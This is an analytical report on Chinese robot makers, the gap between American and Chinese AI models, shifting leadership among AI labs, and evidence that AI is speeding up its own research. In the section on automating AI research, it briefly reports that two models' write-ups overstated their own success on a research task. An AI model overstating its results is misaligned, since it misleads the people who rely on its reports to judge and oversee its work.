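Whether Japanese makers took over faster than Chinese makers depends on when the count starts. Starting with the first companies, Japan was faster. Kawasaki built its first Unimate in 1969, and by 1980, 11 years later, Japan was making more robots than the United States. Siasun, the pioneer of the Chinese industry, was founded in 2000, and Chinese makers did not win half of even their home market until 2024. But Chinese production was too small to show up clearly in the statistics until 2013, and counting from then, Chinese makers also took 11 years.

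Japanese makers had an easier start than Chinese makers, who had to take customers from profitable companies with large sales and decades of experience. In 1969, when Japanese makers were starting out, Unimation was losing money and few factories anywhere used robots.

Chinese companies' robot exports are roughly where Japanese companies' were in 1980, just before Japan's exports took off. Chinese exports are now growing quickly from a similarly low share, but they may not repeat Japan's rise. Japanese robots sold well abroad in the 1980s partly because American makers charged more and had few electric models. Today's leading makers already have good electric robots, and some build them in China at Chinese costs.

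The Chinese industry is as crowded as Japan's was before its shake-out. At least 14 significant robot makers have emerged in China in the past two decades, while none has emerged in Japan since 1985. Margins are thin, so many of the Chinese firms will probably fail or merge, though Japan's shake-out did not weaken its lead.

Foreign makers still have a lot to lose in China, where they sold about 159,000 robots in 2025, more than four times as many as Japan's factories installed. Car plants are the customers they most need to keep. Only ten companies make a robot that can lift more than 600 kilograms. Eight are Japanese or European, but the other two are Chinese, and Chinese suppliers' share of the robots sold to car plants in China rose by nine percentage points in 2024.

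## The American lead over China in AI

American companies have made the most capable AI models since at least 2023, and their only close rivals are Chinese. Estimates of how far Chinese models trailed in 2026 range from a few weeks to about eight months. The American lead is much larger in private investment and in the chips that train the models. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

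### Model capability

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group found that an American model had held the top score since 2023, and that Chinese models reached the same level seven months later on average, with delays ranging from four to 14 months.

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reached 139 with R1, when OpenAI's best model had about 143. Six months later Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145, two points below the best American model. That gap could be chance, since the plausible range for Qwen3 alone ran from 142 to 148. By December 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154, and no Chinese model had clearly improved on Qwen3.

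The US government makes its own estimates through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American ones released only two months earlier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a June model from another Chinese company, Z.ai, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months. On hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind.

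CAISI's estimate of eight months is more believable than DeepSeek's two, although CAISI is not a neutral body. When it published an earlier study of DeepSeek in 2025, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and some were private, so developers could not have trained on those questions. It also gave GLM-5.2 the instructions Z.ai recommended for mathematics, without which the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. DeepSeek, by contrast, chose which of its results to publish.

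The argument changed on 16 July 2026, when Beijing's Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert was more cautious, writing in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the gap between American and Chinese models, which people had put at six to nine months, might have fallen to three to five.

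*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), estimates that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's index. The first index gives 58 percent of its weight to short coding problems and to tasks in which a model acts as an agent, and Kimi K3 was very good at those. In advanced mathematics it was still behind an American model from seven months earlier.

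Kimi K3 was also weak at hacking. It scored 32.2 percent in a joint test by British and American government evaluators, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). This fits an estimate that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in May, which put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026).

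Other analysts give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the news company, put the gap at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The figure fell to about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned newspaper China Daily.

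| Date in 2026 | Who estimated it | Chinese models compared | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Stanford | Best model | 2.7 percent |
| April | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| June | Bloomberg Intelligence | Leading models | 6 percent |
| June | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| July | scaling01, Epoch index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
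| Autumn | Bloomberg Intelligence | Leading models | About 3 percent |

The gap probably narrowed between April and July, since it shrank on every measure, but it was still a matter of months on the broader tests. By late November it looked more likely to grow again. American restrictions could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

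### Why a small score gap can be a long time gap

Stanford's figure of 2.7 percent and CAISI's figure of eight months describe models from almost the same date. They look so different partly because many tests have become too easy. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On a private test of moving programs from one programming language to another, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. An average made up mostly of tests like the mathematics one would make the two models look nearly equal.

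CAISI tries to avoid this by borrowing a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task:

probability of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model solves a task half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI converts capability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

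China could stay the same number of months behind the United States and still fall further behind in what its models can do, if progress speeds up. Epoch AI estimates that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without that training improved by 6 points a year. A country seven months behind would trail by 3.5 points at the slower rate and by about 8 at the faster one.

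Model performance also improves in jumps. If an American company releases a much better model tomorrow, the gap in points widens at once. The usual gap in months stays the same that day, because it is counted from when an American model first matched China's current best. Since January 2026, open-weight models have been four months behind closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI, but 8 points behind on the index. At 14 points a year, closing 8 points takes about seven months.

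The alternative is to look forwards and estimate when China will match today's best American model. The blogger scaling01 put the backward-looking gap at about five months for Kimi K3, but projected that Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its release. The forward-looking figure is closer to what a government wants to know about how long a lead will last, but it depends on the trend continuing.

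Release dates can also understate a lead. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected partners did. Chinese companies may hold models back too, so it is hard to tell how far off a comparison of release dates is.

### Chips and investment

The United States is furthest ahead in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent. The group's *Why America Wins* predicted that those shares would stay about the same until 2027.

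The difference between individual companies can be larger. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

China cannot quickly make up the difference with its own chips. The most advanced chips come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of the plans of the Chinese chip maker Huawei and the American company Nvidia. The analysis projects that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The venture capital firm Wing thinks memory is a tighter limit than processors. Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* estimates that a shortage of Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI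 chip, will limit Huawei to 250,000 to 300,000 of its leading chips in 2026.

Chinese chips are also awkward to use. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that different domestic chips often need different software, so developers spend time adapting their models to each one.

In its latest count, Stanford found $285.9 billion in American private investment in AI, and 50 notable models from the United States to China's 30, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). Comparing only private investment exaggerates the American advantage because it leaves out the tens of billions of dollars that Anthropic says the Chinese government has put into AI and semiconductors.

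Anthropic also argues that Chinese companies lack the capital to compete, though that looked less true by the middle of 2026. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but its market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. A company valued that highly can raise a lot of money, though export controls may stop it from buying the chips it wants.

### How Chinese companies stay close

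If compute mattered as much as Anthropic and the AI Futures Project believe, one might expect a fivefold or tenfold advantage to produce a lead of more than a few months. Chinese developers have several ways to make up for having less compute.

Much of what rivals need to know is public. Companies publish papers and technical descriptions of their models, and rivals can learn a good deal by using them. Staff also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. The AI Futures Project points out that knowledge spreads in every direction, between American companies as well as between countries, and thinks this is why all the leading companies are within about a year of each other. Developers of open-weight models give away even more, because anyone can study the finished model and build on it. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, probably the best open-weight model when it came out, so American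 companies can now learn from Chinese ones this way too.

Chinese engineers have also become good at saving compute. Moonshot trains models to work with numbers stored in four bits, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. A model stored this way needs about a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit model, which is especially useful when memory is scarce.

The most disputed method is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The simplest version works like this:

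1. The developer sends a large number of questions or tasks to a stronger model.
2. It keeps the good answers, including the steps that led to them.
3. It trains its own model to produce similar answers.

A developer can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work, then train on the grades. Either way, the developer avoids some of the expense of finding out what good answers look like.

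Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that developers were using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its models. OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity. All three can see who uses their services, but they compete with the companies they accuse.

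Distillation's contribution is much less clear. According to Brookings, it is probably only part of the explanation. Kimi K3 beat every American model in one ranking of web-page design, which suggests that Moonshot did more than copy. Distillation also takes compute, and a developer that relies on it has to wait for someone else to release a better model.

### Export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Chinese companies found ways round the restrictions. American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Other companies rented chips abroad, which was easier because the law covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their main models in Southeast Asian data centres, according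 to a Financial Times report cited by Anthropic.

American officials tightened the rules twice in 2026. On 31 May they began requiring licences for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to Wing. In November the Commerce Department introduced a rule restricting Chinese access to overseas data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic were strengthening their defences against distillation at the same time. Together, these measures delayed Z.ai's next main model, GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

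Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot may lose only part of that compute.

American policy has changed direction. President Trump approved exports of the H200, a chip two generations behind Nvidia's newest, but by mid-2026 China had not yet allowed companies to import it. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told Egypt Independent that the Chinese government faced a difficult choice because it wanted to build up the country's chip industry, but that industry could not supply enough chips to Chinese AI companies.

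The case for export controls faces the same difficulty, because controls could lengthen the American lead in the 2020s and shorten it in the 2030s. Analysts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the new rules to reduce China's access to chips in the short term and give it more reason to make its own. Anthropic argues that China was already spending heavily on chips before the controls and still has not caught up. That is a fair point about China's motives, but controls also give Chinese chip makers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and those sales could help the chip makers improve.

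### Adoption

A country can benefit from AI without making the best models, if its companies and public services use the models they have. China's government has made such use its main aim. The China specialist Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers wanted a technology that would improve many industries, and were not trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every kind of task. Their "AI Plus" initiative promotes AI in manufacturing, healthcare, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services.

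*Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, contrasts this with the approach of the leading American companies. They have concentrated on models that need enormous amounts of compute, expecting better hardware to produce much greater abilities. The paper argues that China's open models and its industrial strength reinforce each other. If so, Chinese factories could gain more from a slightly worse model than American factories gain from the best one.

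Chinese models do well in the available usage figures, which show which models software developers choose. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in the 30 days to 7 October 2026, more than any other model. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash came third with 55 trillion. Tencent's model was fourth, and the phone maker Xiaomi had two in the top ten.

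These figures overstate China's share of the whole market, because large customers often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They also count tokens, so a cheap model used for a lot of routine work has a large share. Axios quotes an AI investor who expects open models to eventually handle 95 percent of companies' requests, leaving 5 percent for OpenAI and Anthropic. If that 5 percent is the most difficult work, it could still bring in much of the money.

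Price is the usual explanation for the popularity of Chinese models. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks, but that figure compares them with the most expensive American models. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, and found that the DeepSeek model cost less on five of seven tests. It ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. American companies could therefore compete for much of this work by selling smaller models.

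OpenRouter's figures also do not show which country uses AI more. An American firm that runs Kimi on its own servers adds to both Moonshot's popularity and American adoption. Anthropic says that businesses still use Chinese open-weight models less than the leading closed ones, but this too concerns which models businesses choose rather than how much each country uses AI. China's large stock of factory robots does not settle the question either, since a robot can weld car bodies without an AI model. To compare national adoption properly, researchers would have to ask firms in both countries the same questions about how many of their workers and production lines use AI, and how often. Until then, AI Plus is evidence of the Chinese government's goals but does not show how much the country's factories have adopted AI.

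### Forecasts of the American lead

The simplest way to forecast the lead is to extend past trends, but the result depends on the index. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's trend lines have Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, but on Epoch's index the lines never cross. The Artificial Analysis index is capped at 100, so the leader's gains tend to shrink as it nears the cap. Epoch's index has no cap, so its trend is a better guide, although a few releases could change it. An early test is whether a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview by the end of June 2027. If none does, China will have progressed more slowly than scaling01's projection allowed.

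In May 2026 Anthropic argued that the United States could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It asked the government to stop chip smuggling, close off foreign data centres, restrict sales of chip-making equipment and act against distillation. Anthropic argued that with more compute, American companies could run more experiments and find better methods, and that their models would then help with the research, increasing the lead. Without these policies, it expected Chinese models to be only a few months behind American ones, or even to overtake them.

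The forecast requires China's lag to grow substantially. If China was six months behind in June 2026, as CAISI's comparison suggests, Chinese companies would have to make only 18 months' worth of American progress in two years for the lag to reach 12 months by June 2028. For it to reach 24 months, they would have to make only six months' worth. The longest lag Epoch has recorded since 2023 is 14 months.

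Moonshot has warned that it would take twice as long between models if it lost all its overseas compute. If every Chinese company slowed down that much and each new model brought the same improvement as before, China would progress at half the American rate, and the lag would be 18 months by June 2028. The lag could be shorter if companies used the extra time to make bigger improvements, or if they kept some of their overseas compute. The lower end of Anthropic's range looks possible under strict controls, but the upper end would require Chinese progress to almost stop.

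Anthropic would gain from the policies it recommends, because they would weaken companies that sell cheaper alternatives to its models. That is a reason to check its evidence against other sources, though it does not make its argument wrong. Its forecast depends on what governments do, so a small American lead in 2028 would not refute it if the controls had been weak. The forecast would be wrong if the United States enforced the controls well, distillation became rare, and Chinese models were still within about six months of American ones on private tests.

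The AI Futures Project expected China to be three to six months behind the United States through 2028. It assumed that from 2026 China would gather most of its chips into one national project with 10 percent of the world's AI compute, while the leading American company would have 15 to 20 percent. The American lead in models would therefore be modest, even though the United States as a whole had five times as much compute as China.

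In autumn 2026 DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai were still releasing competing models, so China did not appear to have combined its efforts. By the group's reasoning, China should therefore have been more than three to six months behind. CAISI's estimates of six to eight months fit this, but Kimi K3's results fit less well. Either Chinese companies use compute more efficiently than the group expected, or distillation and rented chips have made up the difference.

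The group may also underestimate the value of more researchers. It calculates that if AI enlarged the research workforce a thousandfold, with every new "employee" as good as the best human, progress would be only 25 times faster, because researchers would be short of compute for experiments. It concludes that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in human talent would hardly matter. But if speed rises smoothly with the size of the workforce at the rate those figures imply, two to four times as many researchers would make progress about 40 to 90 percent faster. The true effect would be smaller, since the group's hypothetical researchers are also better than most real ones, but it might not be negligible.

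The AI Futures Project does not sell AI models and says it would prefer an international agreement to a race, but it has a well-known scenario to defend, in which AI begins to improve itself very rapidly in 2027 or 2028. Its forecast of an American win depends on that timing. If the rapid progress comes in the 2030s, the group agrees that China will be in a strong position, because by then it may be making large numbers of its own chips. The argument about compute would be wrong if a Chinese company took the lead before 2029 with clearly less compute than its American rivals.

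The American lead could also survive 2028 and erode more slowly, over 10 to 20 years. Both forecasts allow for this. The AI Futures Project thinks strict controls on chip-making equipment could delay China's independence in advanced chips until the late 2030s. The United States could therefore be 12 months ahead in 2028 and still lose its lead about a decade later.

The possibility that the American lead will erode over 10 to 20 years is hard to test, because the period is long and "erode" could mean anything from shrinking slightly to disappearing. It would be ruled out if Chinese models took a lasting lead on broad tests within the next few years, or if the United States was still as far ahead in models and chips after 20 years as it is now.

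## How long AI companies stay ahead of one another

Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have each had the most capable public AI model at different times. First place on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed hands 11 times between March 2023 and November 2026. Each time OpenAI lost first place, it regained it within three months. Leads in number of users have been steadier.

### First place on one index

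The table combines Epoch AI's dated scores up to the summer of 2026 with the group's later results. A company's spell in the lead ends when another company releases a model with a higher score.

| Company in first place | From | Leading models | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 72 |
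| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | o1-mini, o1 | 194 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | 86 |
| OpenAI | About 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 67 |
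| Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | About 8 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, level | About 17 November 2026 | Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | Not yet over |

Up to 17 November 2026, OpenAI had held first place about 80 percent of the time, Anthropic 16 percent and Google 3 percent. The median completed spell in first place lasted 78 days. A forecast in 2023 that OpenAI would still be at or near the top in late 2026 would have been right, although a forecast that it would stay continuously ahead would have failed within a year.

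Individual models lost first place faster than companies did. Epoch AI calculates that the leading models after GPT-4 led for a median of about seven weeks, and that none lasted as long as 100 days. OpenAI's leads lasted longer than those of its individual models because it often replaced its own leading model, as it did three times between April and October 2025.

A company can stay first this way even if rivals soon catch up with each of its older models. By Epoch AI's scores, the 17 leading models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro went a median of 96 days before another company matched them. GPT-4 went unmatched longest, at 352 days. OpenAI's o3 was next at 216 days, although xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it after 84. China's DeepSeek was the first company to match o1-mini, after 130 days.

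Some changes in the lead may be due to chance. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but each model's score had a plausible range more than six points wide. If the two were equal, OpenAI's first lead lasted until June 2024, or 464 days. Anthropic's lead in the summer of 2026 is just as doubtful. ProPakistani, a news site, reported at the time that Fable 5 had scored 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro 160. Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds tests, and one later calculation puts GPT-5.5 Pro 0.3 points ahead. On those scores, OpenAI's lead that began in December 2025 would have lasted almost nine months.

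OpenAI's lead in autumn 2026 was partly a tie. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as sharing first place. In November, Epoch AI began estimating the probability that one model is better than another (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It estimated that Astra was 99 percent likely to be more capable than Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but only 72 percent likely to be more capable than Opus 5.5.

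### Rankings that disagree

Which model leads can depend on the index. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. But Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra five points behind Fable 5.1 and level with OpenAI's previous model.

Which company leads can depend on the type of work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical part of Epoch AI's index. On software engineering it scored 164, three points below Fable 5.1. A mathematician and a software company could reasonably have disagreed about which firm was ahead.

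In late October, Artificial Analysis named Google's Gemini 4 Carbon its new number one. By 17 November, Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Fable's lead depended on how long the model was allowed to work. Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that the leading models tied at 62 if Fable 5.2 ran one setting below its maximum.

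The research firm SemiAnalysis ranked the models on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though it was poor at software engineering (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). The evidence therefore best supports placing Anthropic and OpenAI close together at the top in late November, with Google not far behind.

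### Models that companies have not released

All of these rankings leave out models that a company is still using privately. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2, it scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's index, which is about four months of progress at the usual rate of 14 points a year. OpenAI matched that score about eight days later.

OpenAI could not have developed GPT-6.2 Astra in eight days, so it must have had a nearly finished model when Fable 5.2 came out. The gap between the two companies' internal models was therefore probably much smaller than five points, and OpenAI may have been ahead.

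Release dates can hide a lead as well as exaggerate one. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that in early November a research system used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. The model might have been Fable 5.2, which came out three days after the news, or something stronger. Earlier in the year Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so the table does not count it. If Mythos Preview was better than OpenAI's public models in April, Anthropic took the lead about two months earlier than the table shows.

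### Users and revenue

ChatGPT's lead in users has lasted much longer than any of OpenAI's spells in first place. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. The total reached 1.2 billion in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

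The gap between the companies is larger than the two figures suggest. Someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but appears in only one of that month's weekly totals, so an app with one billion monthly users has fewer than one billion in a typical week. Both apps' user counts grew by about half in a year, so Gemini was not clearly catching up in percentage terms, and ChatGPT added slightly more people.

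Google gained those 350 million users although it had the top public model on Epoch AI's index for only 23 days of that year. OpenAI kept growing through the summer of 2026, when Anthropic was narrowly ahead. People who use an assistant for everyday questions may not notice a difference of a few points on a hard test, and they may dislike a model that scores well. Mowshowitz found that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative because the model often misunderstood what users wanted, even though it solved very difficult problems.

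The market is also growing fast enough for several companies to gain users at once without taking them from one another. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the number of people using AI almost every day has more than doubled. User totals are therefore weak evidence of customer loyalty.

Revenue has been less stable than user numbers. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. At those rates, a company with a fifth of its rival's revenue would overtake it in about 18 months. Todd expected Anthropic to make up most of the leading companies' combined revenue, though his total leaves out Gemini. That total also combines consumer subscriptions with business spending, so it doesn't directly show which supplier businesses prefer.

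### Why customers stay or switch

An individual can try another assistant in a few minutes, and many people can use two or three at once. Habit is probably the main reason to stay. An assistant may also have stored years of conversations and the user's preferences, which a new one would not have. Google has a further advantage because it can offer Gemini to people who already use its search engine, phones and office software.

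Businesses that reach a model through software can sometimes change supplier by altering a line of code, but making sure that everything still works is harder. Instructions written for one model may produce worse results with another, and a bank or hospital may have to repeat its security checks. Coding tools make switching harder still. When Artificial Analysis compared coding agents in September, it ran OpenAI's model in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code and Meta's in Muse Code. A team that has built its routines around one of these tools has to change those routines as well as the model.

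Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on AI, and a rival supplier offers an equally good model for 20 percent less. Switching would save $50,000 every three months. If testing and retraining cost $100,000, the price advantage has to last six months for the firm to break even. But another company has usually matched a leading model within about three months, and if that company is the firm's current supplier, the firm will have been right to wait. Frequent changes in which model leads can therefore make customers less willing to switch suppliers.

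Suppliers catch up on price as well as ability. GPT-6 Astra cost two and a half times as much per token as the model before it. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored about as well as Astra on Artificial Analysis' main index, at roughly 15 percent of the cost per task. Customers who had stayed with OpenAI got most of the benefit of switching suppliers.

Firms that expect the ranking to keep changing can also design their systems to use several suppliers, which services such as OpenRouter make easier. These customers can switch easily, so a supplier should keep its commercial lead with them only as long as it offers good value. Habit and integration will probably do more to protect ChatGPT's lead with the public than to protect any company's lead among software developers.

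### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The strongest reason to expect one company to pull away from the others is that AI can speed up AI research. The company with the best model uses it to write code, run experiments and suggest new methods. This helps it build a better model sooner, which speeds up its research again. A better model can also bring in revenue that pays for more compute.

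The most direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. METR used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with research probably caused most of the increase.

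Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, on the grounds that it could help others speed up too. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. In an earlier review, from May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's reasoning in a report assessing the risk from AI-assisted research. METR judged a staff survey in the report to be weak evidence because of its small sample and how the questions were asked. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it.

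Faster improvement on well-specified tasks may not mean equally fast improvement on everything else. Still, Fable 5.2 fits METR's finding, because the top score on Epoch AI's index rose five points in the 67 days between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, about twice the usual rate. This is only one jump, as Bogaart and colleagues point out, and OpenAI made a similar one almost at once.

In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI reported how often its own agents finish research tasks without help. In October they finished an estimated 46 percent of the tasks staff gave them that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

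If agents could do 46 percent of all research work instantly, the rest would take 54 percent of the original time, and research would go about 1.9 times as fast. The real effect is likely to be smaller because staff choose which tasks to hand over, they have to check the results, and failed attempts can waste time. Longer tasks may also be harder for the agents.

Work that cannot be sped up may limit overall progress. Readers discussing an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, considered a laboratory where coding takes half the time and the other half cannot be shortened. Even instant coding would at most double output, because researchers could spend only twice as long on the other work. One reader said they could test product ideas more cheaply but found good ones no more often than before. Some at METR dispute Kwa's own conclusions.

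Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Scores on DeepMind's internal index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and greater investment by the organisation.

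About a month later, DeepMind leader Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed in those weeks, or the two statements may be based on different standards. An index measured over time is better evidence than a remark in an interview, so the October finding deserves more weight until DeepMind publishes newer figures.

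In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested a harder part of research by asking models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their success. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

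The models in that test were better at carrying out research than at finding a new method. One task cannot represent all of a laboratory's work, and people working with AI may do much better than AI alone. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reached a similar result with newer models and ordinary office work. Neither of the two top models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

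These reports suggest that AI is speeding up some research, probably by a lot at Anthropic, while people still supply many of the ideas. But a company can speed up without increasing its lead if its rivals speed up too.

### When a lead would widen

For a lead to widen, the leader's gain from its own AI has to be larger than what rivals gain from their AI and from copying. A simple model makes the condition clearer:

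change in the lead per year = r(a − b) − cL

L is the lead in index points, and r is the number of points a year that either company would gain without help from AI. The leader's AI raises that rate by a fraction a, and the rival's raises it by a fraction b. The last term represents copying, which grows with the lead because a company further behind has more to learn. The constant c sets how quickly copying closes the gap.

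Suppose r is 14 points a year, the leader's AI doubles its speed (a = 1) and the rival's AI raises its speed by half (b = 0.5). Before copying, the leader gains seven points a year on its rival. If c is 2, copying alone would halve a gap in about four months. The lead stops growing at 3.5 points, equal to three months of progress at the original rate, because copying then cancels the leader's extra speed. If copying is a quarter as fast, the lead grows to 14 points, or a year's progress. These values are invented, but they show that even a permanent advantage in research speed need not produce a lead that keeps growing.

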